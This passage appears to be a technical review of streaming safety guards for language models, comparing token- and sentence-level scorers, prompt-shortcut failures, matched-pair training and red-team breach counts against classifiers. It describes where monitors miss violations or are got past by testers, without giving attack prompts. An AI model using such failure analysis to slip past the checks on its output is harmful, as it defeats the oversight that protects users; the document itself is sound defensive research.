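Averaged over five benchmarks, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within their first two sentences and raised a false alarm at some point in 7.41% of safe ones. At ten tokens per sentence, the typical alarm comes within about the first 20 tokens. That is timely if the response is harmful from the start. But if a response turns harmful in its fifth sentence, an alarm in the first still counts as a success, though it would be premature for a prefix score. Yu and colleagues don't report the delay from the annotated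 sentence to the alarm, so we can't tell how much of the 90.5% is good timing rather than guesses based on the prompt.

The delay for the reader is small at ordinary speeds. One check takes $D = 36$ milliseconds on average. If the main model writes $v$ tokens per second and each piece has $m$ tokens, then each check except the last adds

$$\max\left(0,\; D - \frac{m}{v}\right)$$

to the total, because the model writes the next piece during the check. At 40 tokens a second, a ten-token piece takes 250 milliseconds, so only the final check adds to the total, and it adds 36 milliseconds. If the model stopped and waited for every check, a response of 16 pieces would take 576 milliseconds longer. Checks start to hold the text up at about 280 tokens a second, and at 320 the total delay is still only about a tenth of a second.

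These simulations use pieces of average length. Real pieces vary, and at 160 tokens a second any piece of fewer than six tokens is generated before the check on the previous piece finishes. The reader also waits for the first piece and its check, which together take just under 0.3 seconds at 40 tokens a second.

### Do token scorers raise more false alarms?

Yu and colleagues' results don't support their argument against guards that judge each token. They argue that single tokens carry too little meaning, so these guards make unstable decisions and raise frequent false alarms. The table compares SentGuard with the 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard. In it, a false alarm is an alarm at any point in a safe response, and "caught" is the share of unsafe responses flagged within the first two sentences.

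| Benchmark | False alarms: Stream | False alarms: Gen | False alarms: SentGuard | Caught: Stream | Caught: Gen | Caught: SentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 10.8% | 14.0% | 7.9% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.5% |
| SafeRLHF | 15.3% | 20.2% | 15.2% | 92.0% | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| XSTest | 3.8% | 5.2% | 4.6% | 89.7% | 91.0% | 92.3% |
| WildGuardTest | 4.0% | 7.9% | 4.5% | 52.8% | 71.5% | 88.7% |
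| StreamSafe | 12.6% | 45.4% | 4.8% | 36.9% | 52.0% | 89.8% |

Stream, the token-level version, has fewer false alarms than Gen, the finished-response version, on all five benchmarks, and fewer than SentGuard on two. But its first alarm comes later than Gen's on all five. On WildGuardTest, the first alarm comes on average at sentence 13.2 for Stream, 8.3 for Gen and 2.6 for SentGuard. On the four benchmarks that Yu and colleagues didn't build, Stream and SentGuard have nearly the same average rate of false alarms, at 8.5% and 8.1%, but SentGuard catches 91% of unsafe responses within two sentences and Stream catches 78%. A more cautious alarm threshold could give Stream fewer false alarms and later detection, whatever unit it scores.

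The way Yu and colleagues ran the guards weakens the comparison further. They gave every guard the response up to the end of each sentence and recorded one verdict per prefix. Gen wasn't designed for unfinished text, and Stream normally gives a verdict at every token. The paper doesn't explain how Stream's token labels became one verdict per prefix. If only the last token's label counted, a typical 160-token response gave Stream 16 chances to raise a false alarm instead of 160, and its false-alarm rate in normal use could be higher than the table suggests. If any flagged token counted, the result should be close to normal use.

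Fang and colleagues ran Stream through its official interface and counted a response as unsafe if the guard triggered at any point. A proper test of Yu and colleagues' claim would run Stream the same way on their safe responses. Their table compares differently trained guards at the same sentence boundaries, so it provides little evidence on whether tokens or sentences are the better unit.

The StreamSafe results show that a guard trained on finished responses can raise many more false alarms when it judges unfinished ones. Gen has an F1 of 95.3 on complete responses. The test set has 517 unsafe responses and 683 safe ones, so that F1 means Gen made at most about 51 errors. Even if all of them were false alarms, it would have wrongly flagged only about 7.5% of the safe responses. When it judged the same responses sentence by sentence, it wrongly flagged 45.4% of the safe ones. WildGuard,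 another guard for finished responses, similarly had an F1 of 95.4 on complete responses and a false-alarm rate of 45.2% on partial ones.

StreamSafe's responses include the model's reasoning, and in a safe response the model may well reason about the harmful request before declining it. The published false-alarm rate of a guard built for finished responses no longer applies when the guard runs on partial text, so the operator should measure it again.

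### The unit of reward in training

The full response is always available during training, so even a reward for its first sentence can depend on the ending. Scoring a smaller unit helps only if it gives a more precise signal about what the model should change.

In 2023, Wu and colleagues matched the unit to the type of fault in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They trained a model to answer questions at length, using three reward models based on human annotations. One judged parts of sentences for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence. Another judged whole sentences for factual errors, and a third judged the complete response for missing information. Each reward goes to the last token of the unit it belongs to. If $e_{k,j}$ is the last token of unit $j$ for fault type $k$, then token $t$ receives

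$$d_t = \sum_k \sum_j \mathbf{1}[\,t = e_{k,j}\,]\; w_k\, R_k(x, r, j)$$

where $R_k$ is the reward model for that type of fault and $w_k$ its weight. (Training also includes the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model.) The last token of a response can collect all three rewards, while most tokens get none.

The separate weights matter because the rewards conflict. A model can avoid irrelevant phrases by writing less, but it needs to write more to be complete. Wu and colleagues made answers shorter or longer by changing the weight on relevance. Their combined method did better than training on overall preferences, but it also used a different kind of annotation, so the smaller units can't account for all of the improvement.

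Their experiment on toxic text is a cleaner test, because the same automatic scorer supplied both kinds of reward. One model got a single reward for the whole text, while the other got a reward after every sentence, equal to the fall in the toxicity score since the previous sentence. The model with sentence rewards produced less toxic text. This is the setting closest to R1, where the fault is usually in one place.

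In one comparison on AlpacaEval 2, token rewards also beat a single reward for the whole response, 45.81 to 40.77. Despite this gain, the same researchers later moved to segments, which are longer than tokens. In the minimal-edit experiment described earlier, Xu and colleagues found almost no difference between token rewards and one reward per response when both used the same data.

Sentence rewards don't necessarily require sentence annotations. In 2025, Qiu and colleagues described a way to learn them from ordinary preference pairs in *Sentence-level Reward Model Can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*. A sentence's reward is the reward model's score at its end minus the score at its start. If $R_j$ is the score after sentence $j$ and there are $J$ sentences, the response's score is a weighted sum,

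$$\sum_{j=1}^{J} \alpha_j\,(R_j - R_{j-1})$$

with weights $\alpha_j$ from an attention mechanism. The weights are important. If they were all equal, the intermediate scores would cancel, as they do in RED, and training would affect only the total. With unequal weights, each intermediate score $R_j$ stays in the sum with the factor $\alpha_j - \alpha_{j+1}$, so the preference data also shape the scores between sentences.

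On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, this model beat an ordinary response-level one by 2.7%. Because RewardBench compares complete responses, this result doesn't show that the model penalizes the right sentence. In principle, the weights could move credit between sentences without changing which response scores higher.

### Choosing a unit for R1, R2 and R3

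For R1, the token is a good unit. With a buffer of a few tokens, a token scorer can stop an insult before the user sees it, while a sentence-level guard would also hold back all of the polite text. In training, a token scorer can penalize the insulting phrase without penalizing the rest of the answer, which matters if the rest was good advice.

R2 suits a check on each phrase or short sentence. "50" becomes a dose only when "mg" follows, and a guard that holds back the whole phrase can keep the reader from seeing the figure. A guard that writes its verdict can also take the operator's instructions in its prompt, though it too would need training to use them. Its sentence splitter would have to keep "2.5 mg" together. The wait of about 0.3 seconds for the first words seems a minor drawback in a medical assistant. If the operator can't accept the wait, a token scorer with a two- or three-token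 buffer is the next best choice, provided it reacts at "mg" rather than several words later.

R3 needs a check of the complete response, because the assistant may still add the reminder before it finishes. Training should give one reward for the reminder at the end of the response, as Wu and colleagues did for missing information. To avoid delaying the answer, the operator can stream the text as usual and run the check once the assistant has finished, since a missing line about the pharmacist can still be added then.

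## When the same words comply in one context and violate in another

Under R2, the medical assistant may write "take 50 mg twice a day" to a nurse on a ward but not to a member of the public. A scorer for R2 has to get four cases right, and the table shows how two faulty scorers would handle them.

| Users | Answer | Correct verdict | Scorer that looks only for a dose | Scorer that looks only at the users |
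|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | States a dose | Violates | Flags | Flags |
| Public | Refers to the label | Complies | Passes | Flags |
| Clinicians | States a dose | Complies | Flags | Passes |
| Clinicians | Refers to the label | Complies | Passes | Passes |

Each faulty scorer gets three of the four cases right. If the cases are equally common, both scorers catch every violation, half of their flags are false, and both have an F1 of 0.67, so an operator can't tell from the F1 alone which fault a scorer has. The operator can identify the scorer that looks only at the users by testing two different answers to the same public user, and the one that looks only for a dose by testing the same dose sent to the public and to clinicians.

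Nearly all published measurements of these two errors are about harm in general, not a specific rule like R2. Several also come from guard models that classify prompts or finished texts, so they show which mistakes a network tends to make but not at which token it makes them.

### Alarming words in harmless text

Lenin and colleagues found that HaloGuard 2.0, before its corrective training, flagged "crack" meaning a pastry, "coke" meaning the drink and "kill the lights". *GLiGuard* (2026) reports the same problem in a prompt classifier, which flagged figurative uses of "charge", "punish" and "burn it down". Some of the classifier's other false alarms were defensible, because the benchmark had labelled questionable content as safe. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) uses the XSTest example "How can I not bomb the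 test at school?" to explain why a guard has to read the words around "bomb".

If a guard reacts to individual words, it should raise more false alarms when a harmless prompt contains more trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on harmless prompts with one, two or three trigger words, and its counts imply 113 prompts in each group. Granite flagged 2 prompts with one trigger word and 12 with three. Qwen3Guard's count rose from 0 to 4 and WildGuard's from 1 to 3, though these numbers are small. Neither ShieldGemma nor LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own system, flagged any. But a guard can also avoid false alarms by flagging very little. In Lenin and colleagues' comparison of guards on prompts, the largest ShieldGemma model had the lowest average F1, at 70.0.

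*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares three guards with a blocklist that removes any sentence containing one of its sexual terms. Two of the guards agreed with the blocklist at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.50, not much below their agreement with each other, which was 0.60. Llama Guard's agreement with the blocklist was only 0.25. Some agreement is expected because text that breaks a rule on sexual content often contains such terms. The guards also respond to more than vocabulary, since each flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of the 257,210 sentences that the blocklist and three other filters had all passed.

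The opposite error is missing a violation that contains no alarming word. *Safety-Flag* (2026) gives the example "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which has no slur or profanity. One general-purpose language model acting as moderator let it through, while two others flagged it. In the same benchmark, a harmless statement a person made about themselves triggered a false positive.

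Quotation and criticism are harder because the alarming words do refer to something harmful. Someone who repeats a hateful claim to rebut it mentions the claim without making it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) argues that classifiers which miss this distinction remove the replies along with the abuse, silencing people the abuse already targets. The medical assistant might write "Ignore the website that says to take 50 mg twice a day". A scorer that looks for doses would flag "mg", although the sentence warns against the dose. The warning comes before the dose, so a causal scorer could use it.

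*Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), a study by the compliance company Vanta, measured this error in a scorer that searches code for text patterns. Such a scorer can't tell code that uses an insecure setting from code that checks for the setting in order to reject it. When it first searched 16 programs for insecure acts, it raised ten flags, all false. Over the whole checklist, it disagreed with a grader that read for meaning on 27 of 216 judgments, and in 21 of those it scored good code too low. It also passed a database configuration that could delete its data, because a condition in the code computed the bad value, so the value itself never appeared in the text. A trained network should make these errors less often than a pattern search.

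There is less evidence about fiction than about the other contexts. *PGuard* names role-play and fictional framing as cases that still need targeted tests. The correct verdict can also be unclear. For example, if a user asks for a short story and a doctor in it says "take 50 mg twice a day", R2's wording doesn't make clear whether the assistant has stated a dose.

An operator's instructions change what is allowed, but a guard may not apply the change. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gave models one narrow criterion at a time. Some models blocked requests that mentioned a harmful procedure the criterion didn't cover, and passed text that it did cover. Both errors suggest that the models relied on a general idea of harm instead of the criterion. A guard with that fault would probably pass the dose that R2 bars.

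*SafePyramid* (2026) is a benchmark for this ability. The guard receives a policy in its prompt and must list the rules that the text breaks. A harder level rewrites the rules under a policy framework that the guard hasn't seen. A guard that did well on it would be a good candidate for checking R1, R2 and R3, but its output doesn't show where in the text the violations occur.

### Judging the prompt instead of the answer

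A scorer can use the prompt alone to predict fairly well whether the answer will be harmful. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested this on data in which 3.6% of prompt-response pairs are harmful. Four trained classifiers, given only the prompt, had a precision of 0.46 to 0.49 and an F1 of 0.53 or 0.54, so they caught roughly 60% of the harmful pairs. In 10,000 interactions, such a classifier would block about 220 of the 360 harmful ones and about 240 harmless ones. More than half of its blocks would be mistakes, but the prompt is still very informative, since blocking at random would be right only 3.6% of the time.

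*PGuard* also shows how much the answer can help a classifier avoid false alarms. The largest Qwen3Guard model for complete texts flagged 12.9% of the harmless prompts in XSTest but only 1.8% of the safe responses. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations, it flagged 13.0% of benign queries and 3.9% of benign responses.

HaloGuard 2.0 receives both the prompt and the answer, but a network doesn't have to use everything in its input. Lenin and colleagues tested which part it used with 332 matched pairs. Each pair consists of one prompt and two answers, one of which is safe throughout while the other turns harmful partway. The model gets a pair right if it flags the harmful answer and passes the safe one. They fixed this test set before they generated any corrective training data, and its prompts don't occur in training. The first-phase model did poorly (the counts follow from the percentages):

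| Answers flagged | Share of pairs | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the harmful one | 13.9% | 46 |
| Both | 45.8% | 152 |
| Neither | 40.4% | 134 |
| Only the safe one | 0% | 0 |

In 86% of the pairs, the harmful answer and the harmless one got the same verdict. The verdict must have depended mostly on what the two answers share, which is mainly the prompt. The median first alarm on the harmful answers came 40 tokens before the onset of harm, which also supports this.

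The score at the first token gives similar evidence. In an intermediate version of the model, it was 0.59 on responses the model went on to falsely flag and 0.24 on those it didn't. A first word such as "Sure" or "The" carries little information, so nearly all of that gap has to come from the prompt.

Lenin and colleagues also draw a conclusion from the zero in the last row, arguing that a model that read the answers would sometimes get a pair backwards. This seems to me the weakest part of their case, because a model that read the answers perfectly would never do so either.

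The 46 split verdicts show that the answers had some influence. If the answers had affected the scores only through random noise, about half of those verdicts should have gone the wrong way, and none did. The results fit a score that depends mostly on the prompt, with a small addition for harmful text. That addition changes the verdict only when the prompt puts the score close to the threshold.

The model learned this from a corpus in which 97.8% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first token. The label changed partway through in only 0.65% of all responses, so a model could fit more than 99% of the data by assigning the correct score at the start of each response and never changing it.

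The prompt contains much of the information the model needs to choose. If all the unsafe responses answered harmful prompts, they made up 55% of the answers to those prompts and none of the answers to the others. The corpus also contains 94,455 refusals, which can usually be recognized from their first few words. Reading further would have lowered the training loss very little, so training put little pressure on the model to learn to do it.

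### Matched pairs as a repair, and their price

Adding safe examples on dangerous topics doesn't cure this by itself. As described earlier, relabelling borderline responses as safe without harmful counterparts cost Lenin and colleagues' model 17 points of recall. Pairs remove the benefit of the shortcut. Suppose that every prompt in the training data has one safe answer and one that is harmful from its first word. The prompt then says nothing about the label, and the best score that a model can give from the prompt alone is 0.5. Its loss at each token is

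$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{2} = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

which is the loss of an untrained model that gives every token a probability of one half. To do any better, the model has to read the answer.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a prompt classifier, describes a set of harmless prompts for every harmful subcategory. These prompts share the harmful ones' topic and vocabulary and differ only in intent, so individual terms such as "chlorine gas" and "malware" appear in both harmless and harmful prompts.

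A judge can more easily rely on surface cues when the two texts in a pair don't match closely. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) trains judges on one criterion at a time and changes only the response. In its worked example, one response gives illegal instructions and the other is a refusal, so a judge could separate them by recognising the phrasing of a refusal. HaloGuard's pairs make this harder because their wording and length are similar.

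In an early version of HaloGuard's corrective data, the safe and unsafe answers in each pair came from different language models, so the model being trained could tell them apart by their source. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on the matched-pair test from 13.9% to 88%, but raised the average F1 on the six benchmarks by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues attribute part of the gap between these gains to the model recognising which generator had written an answer. They then had the same generator write both answers.

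This episode also shows that the test can overstate a model's ability, because its pairs came from the same pipeline as the corrective data. A model trained on that data can score well by learning patterns specific to the pipeline, without learning to recognize harm. The first-phase model wasn't trained on the corrective data, so its 13.9% isn't inflated in this way. High scores after corrective training need support from other data. The report gives no matched-pair score for the released model.

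The benchmark results offer some support for this. F1 rose most on XSTest-Response, by 17.4 points, and on WildGuardTest, by 13.0. Both consist mainly of safe responses, many to prompts that sound harmful, and these are the cases where judging a response by its prompt causes false alarms. On XSTest-Response, the false-alarm rate fell from 14.1% to 5.4%.

Averaging the corrected model with the first-phase one made timing worse because it brought back some of the old dependence on the prompt. In the round described earlier, averaging lowered onset recall by 25 points and raised F1 by less than five.

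### Pairs in which only the context changes

HaloGuard's pairs keep the prompt fixed and change the answer. These pairs aren't enough for R2, because the exemption for clinicians is in the prompt. A scorer trained only on them might learn to give the operator's instructions too little weight. It also needs pairs in which "take 50 mg twice a day" stays the same and the operator's description of the users changes.

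*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds pairs like this for software agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools and moving data. Its monitor evaluates each proposed action, not each token. Each pair contains an unsafe run and a harmless one with the same goal and earlier steps. The two differ in a single permission, recipient, action or fact about where some information came from. A monitor can't tell them apart by the presence of personal data, because both contain it.

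They also use the monitor's own false alarms. When the same kind of false alarm recurs, the monitor writes a rule that explains when the action is harmless. The system keeps the rule only if it clears at least half of the sampled false alarms and none of the known violations in the check, including the unsafe counterparts from the pairs. Under R2, the rule "a dose is fine if the conversation mentions a hospital" would fail this check if it cleared a dose for a patient who had just come home from the hospital.

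Across five benchmarks, StepSafe's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate was 53.0 points, compared with 46.2 for the comparison guard. The whole training method produced that gain, so it doesn't show how much the pairs contributed.

### Scoring the answer together with the conversation

A scorer can't be trained to use context it never receives. The output classifier that Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025 reads only the output. People trying to get around a guard can exploit information it doesn't receive, and they did so in Anthropic's tests.

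A year later, Cunningham, Wei, Sharma and colleagues (2026) published a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Its exchange classifier first judges the prompt alone, then judges the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes, using the conversation as context each time. It reuses stored computation, so it doesn't reprocess the whole conversation for every batch.

Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. The team counted a serious breach when a single approach worked on more than five of them. The last column gives the share of ordinary traffic each system refused.

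| System | Relative computing cost | Serious breaches | Test queries | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had fewer than half as many breaches per query as the older system and refused about half as much ordinary traffic. However, the breach counts are small. The exchange classifier had two breaches in 226,000 queries, compared with 4.2 expected at the older system's rate, and a count of two or fewer would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 breaches in 993,000 queries, which is better evidence of an improvement, although the questions and the testers' rewards changed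 between some of the tests. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to check outputs than the older system, so access to the conversation may not explain all of the improvement.

These tests don't show whether the answer affects the classifier's output. All eight target questions were dangerous, so a classifier that used only the question could have done well. The team reused its input classifier without training it specifically on questions paired with answers. The low refusal rate shows that the classifier doesn't flag everything, but it could still flag every question about chemical or biological weapons, since few ordinary users ask about them. Testing it on safe and harmful answers to the same dangerous questions would show whether its output depends on the answer.

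More context can also mislead a guard. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added harmless Wikipedia articles to the guards' input, as happens when an assistant looks up documents before it answers. The articles pushed verdicts towards "safe", which reduced false alarms on safe queries but also made the guards miss more unsafe ones. A medical assistant that retrieves drug leaflets would give its scorer a lot of similarly harmless text, and the one line about who the users are could easily have too little effect.

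### Sending flagged text to a slower reader

In the two-stage system from Cunningham, Sharma and colleagues, a small exchange classifier checks all traffic and sends about 10% of it to one roughly three times as large. Their final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a scoring head on the internal states of the model it guards. The training labels cover whole exchanges, so an ordinary loss would teach the probe a forecast, which can be high on a harmless opening. The team therefore weights the loss at each token by

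$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}$$

where $\bar{z}_t$ is the probe's raw score averaged over the last 16 tokens and $\tau$ is 1. Suppose a harmful answer has 100 opening tokens at $-3$ and 50 harmful ones at $+3$. The opening then gets only 0.5% of the weight, so the probe can score it as harmless at almost no cost. In a harmless answer, a confident alarm gets a large weight and a large penalty.

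The weighting doesn't remove the prompt shortcut completely. If the prompt pushes the score to $+3$ from the first token, the loss on a harmful answer doesn't train the probe to lower it. Only harmless answers to similar prompts do that, so the training data must still include them. The probe did flag harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

In use, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combines the two raw scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Keeping the probe's score makes sense because the probe and the larger classifier make different mistakes. In tests on about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain dangerous answers, the probe and a separate classifier worked better together than either did alone.

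*PGuard* tests a similar arrangement, but there the second reader is a guard that reasons in writing before its verdict. These are the results for responses to a set of difficult prompts:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token scorer alone | 95.0% | 86.4% | 90.5 |
| Slower reader alone | 90.5% | 86.4% | 88.4 |
| Token scorer, then slower reader | 100% | 86.4% | 92.7 |

The second reader raises precision and leaves recall unchanged, but the evidence is thin. The percentages are consistent with a test that had as few as 22 unsafe responses, where the scorer caught 19 of them and wrongly flagged one safe response. If the test was that small, the whole gain in precision comes from clearing one false alarm.

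The result on ordinary instructions, described earlier, rests on more cases. There the second reader cleared roughly 45 of about 61 flagged responses and left 16 blocked, or 0.056% of all responses. It would have blocked 0.144% if it had read every response on its own.

This division of labour suits R2 because a token scorer can flag every dose without information about who the users are, and the slower reader can check the operator's instructions. According to Lenin and colleagues, several recent guards, including GPT-OSS-Safeguard and Shieldstral, accept a policy written by the operator, and all of them work on finished responses. The system would have to hold back the sentence with the dose until the reader finishes its check.

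On a ward where half of the answers contain a dose, the slower reader would have to check half of them. If the operator has said that all the users are clinicians, switching the dose scorer off would take less computation and be more reliable. The slower reader is worth using when whether a dose is allowed depends on the conversation, for example if the operator's instructions allow doses only for users who have signed in as hospital staff.

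## Violations that no single token carries

A slower reviewer can correct a token scorer only on the text the scorer sends it. When the medical assistant gives a dose and ends its answer without mentioning a pharmacist, every word could also appear in a compliant answer, so the scorer may flag nothing. Other violations come from a one-sided choice of facts, from true sentences that mislead together, or from repeating advice that would have been fine once. How well a token scorer can handle such rules depends largely on when in the response a violation becomes certain.

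### When a violation becomes certain

In program verification, the mathematical study of whether software meets its specification, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. ("Safety" here does not mean freedom from harm.) *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) proposes a formal definition of liveness and proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

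Write $\sigma$ for a run of a program, $\sigma_{\le i}$ for its first $i$ steps and $\beta$ for a possible continuation. If $P$ is a safety property, every run that violates it has a point of no return:

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\, \forall \beta:\; \sigma_{\le i}\,\beta \notin P$$

If $P$ is a liveness property, every finite beginning $\alpha$ can still turn out well:

$$\forall \alpha\;\, \exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

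R1 behaves like a safety property, because nothing the assistant writes later can undo an insult. R3 behaves like a liveness property, because the assistant can still add the line about the pharmacist at any point after stating the dose.

The 1985 definitions apply to infinite runs, as Manolios and Trefler (2003) point out, but a response ends. If the end marker counts as a token, a finished response has no continuations, so a response that breaks R3 also has a point of no return at its last token. Read literally, the definition then makes every rule about finished responses a safety property. The definitions are still useful in practice for asking whether a violation can become certain before the response ends. A length limit can make it certain slightly earlier. If the assistant has to stop at 500 tokens and the reminder takes ten, it can no longer comply once it has written 491 without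 starting the reminder.

Work on monitoring finite runs has a more useful classification. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) uses four verdicts, which apply to responses as follows:

| Verdict on the text so far | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporarily satisfied | Complies, but could still violate | R1 before any insult |
| Permanently satisfied | Complies whatever follows | A rule to name the medicine, once the answer has named it |
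| Temporarily violated | Doesn't comply, but still could | R3 after the dose and before the reminder |
| Permanently violated | No continuation can comply | R1 after an insult |

*LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) explains that a monitor can stop once it reaches a permanent verdict, while a temporary verdict may still change. A latched flag, which no later score can withdraw, is therefore justified only for a permanent violation. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) calls this condition impartiality, meaning that a verdict on a prefix should hold for every continuation. Plain yes-or-no verdicts on finite runs don't always meet this condition.

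A prefix score can't distinguish permanent violations from temporary ones. If there is no doubt about what counts as a dose or an insult, the prefix score is 1 for both. The forecast is also 1 after a permanent violation, but it can be anywhere between 0 and 1 after a temporary one.

An operator can sometimes rewrite a rule so that violations become certain earlier. If R3 required the reminder in the sentence right after the dose, a violation would be permanent at the end of that sentence, and a streaming scorer could detect it there. But a good answer that closes with the reminder would then also count as a violation. Rules that mix two kinds of requirement are easier to handle because they can be split. In "Never state more than 100 mg, and always mention a pharmacist", a token scorer can check the dose limit, while the pharmacist requirement needs a check at the end.

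### R3, token by token

Suppose the assistant writes three more sentences after every dose. In 100 such answers, 70 give the reminder in the first of these sentences, 15 in the second and 5 in the third, while 10 never give it. These invented numbers determine the forecast for an answer that hasn't given the reminder yet:

| Position | Answers still without the reminder | Answers that never give it | Forecast of a violation |
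|---|---|---|---|
| End of the dose sentence | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| End of the first sentence after it | 30 | 10 | 0.33 |
| End of the second | 15 | 10 | 0.67 |
| End of the answer | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |

The forecast rises, correctly predicting the omission, although no word in the response is wrong. If the first word of each sentence already shows whether the sentence is the reminder, the whole rise falls on that word. "Drink" in "Drink plenty of water" would then raise the forecast from 0.10 to 0.33. Highlighting "Drink" would not show a reviewer what is missing, and deleting the advice about water wouldn't fix the omission. Methods that reward each token by the change in the forecast would also penalise "Drink".

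Stopping the answer also causes violations. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would interrupt 15 of the 100 answers at the start of the second sentence. Five of those would have included the reminder if they had continued, so the filter raises the number of violations from 10 to 15.

A forecast is more useful for steering which token comes next. If the assistant is about to end its answer without the reminder, choosing the end marker raises the forecast to 1, while choosing "Check", as the start of "Check this with your pharmacist", lowers it almost to 0. A system that favours tokens with low forecasts would make the assistant more likely to add the reminder.

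Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, describe a way to train such forecasts, though they use it only for harm. Their guard, StreamGuard, learns from sampled endings. At selected positions in a training response, four language models each write four continuations, and a judge scores each completed text between 0 and 1. The target is the average of the $M = 16$ scores:

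$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} O\big(x,\; r_{\le t}\, e^{(m)}\big)$$

where $e^{(m)}$ is a sampled ending and $O$ is the judge. At the last token the target is the label of the finished response. With a judge that checked for the reminder, the same method could teach a forecast for R3.

The results would depend heavily on which models write the endings. StreamGuard raised its alarm by the end of the first unsafe sentence in 93.8% of unsafe test responses when a Llama model alone wrote the endings, but in only 85.9% when a Qwen model alone wrote them. Under R3, if the sampled models nearly always mention a pharmacist, the targets will be close to zero even when the assistant in use rarely mentions one.

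With all four models, StreamGuard's largest version was on time in 92.6% of responses, compared with 89.9% for the Qwen3Guard streaming model of the same size. However, the opening sentence is already unsafe in 91% of the test responses. The result therefore provides little evidence about detecting harm that emerges late, and none about detecting a violation that becomes certain only at the end.

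### Text that a later sentence corrects

Suppose an operator adds a rule against leaving the user with a false belief, and the assistant writes: "Antibiotics cure colds. Many people believe this, but colds are caused by viruses, and antibiotics don't work on them." A prefix score of 0.9 would be reasonable after the first sentence, which is false, but the score should drop close to zero after the second, which corrects it.

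A latched rule would stop the answer at "colds". The reader would then see the false claim without its refutation, so the filter would cause the violation it was meant to prevent.

If later text could withdraw every flag, an assistant that gave instructions for a poison and added "but never do this" would get a low final violation score, although the instructions would be just as usable. Whether a correction should count depends on what the rule protects. A refutation can correct a false belief, but it doesn't remove a recipe or a dose from the reader's screen. Whether flags latch must therefore be decided separately for each rule, which a single score for general harm doesn't allow.

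FreoStream, the filter from Wang and colleagues, aims to reduce premature flags such as the one on "how to overdose". It adds a verifier to a small Qwen3Guard streaming model:

1. The streaming model classifies each token.
2. When it calls a token unsafe, the verifier writes a summary of what will probably come next.
3. The verifier reasons about the existing text and the predicted text together, then gives its own verdict.
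4. The system blocks the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

The verifier is the same network with a small set of added weights. To create the training data, GPT-4o read partial responses and summarized how they were likely to continue, and a second model discarded summaries that didn't match the real continuation. GPT-4o then received the correct verdict and wrote the reasoning.

Wang and colleagues also trained the streaming model further. They compute one gradient, $g_s$, from token-level safety labels and another, $g_r$, from the reasoning examples. (A gradient is the direction in which to adjust the weights.) They keep only the part of $g_r$ that lies along $g_s$ and add it to $g_s$:

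$$g = g_s + c\, g_s = (1 + c)\, g_s, \qquad c = \frac{\langle g_r, g_s \rangle}{\lVert g_s \rVert^2 + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The second form shows that the reasoning examples can change the size of the step, or reverse it if $c$ is below $-1$, but can't otherwise change its direction. So the benefit of this part may come mostly from extra training on token labels.

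The tests measure how often the system refuses harmless but sensitive requests and how often attacks get harmful text through. Each figure is an average over four test sets, with GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 as the guarded model.

| System | Harmless requests refused (GPT-4o / R1) | Attacks that succeed (GPT-4o / R1) |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming model alone | 28.4% / 19.4% | 17.2% / 8.6% |
| With further training only | 28.7% / 20.9% | 12.0% / 6.5% |
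| With the verifier only | 7.1% / 9.3% | 17.1% / 8.7% |
| FreoStream (both) | 7.2% / 9.4% | 12.5% / 6.4% |

The verifier accounts for nearly all of the fall in refusals, and the further training accounts for the fall in successful attacks. Adding the verifier can only let more text through, so the slight drop in successful attacks on R1, from 6.5% to 6.4%, must be noise. The attack results may overstate the system's resistance, because two of the four attack methods also supplied training examples.

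Like the streaming model, the verifier has only the prompt and the prefix, so it adds computation and training but no information. After "Antibiotics cure colds", it has to predict whether a refutation will follow. Holding the sentence in a buffer until the next one arrives would remove the need to predict, but it would delay the output.

FreoStream's design has a more basic limit for R3, because the verifier runs only after the streaming model has flagged a token and can only clear existing flags. An answer without the reminder contains nothing to flag, so the verifier never runs to predict that the reminder will be missing.

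### Omissions and checklists

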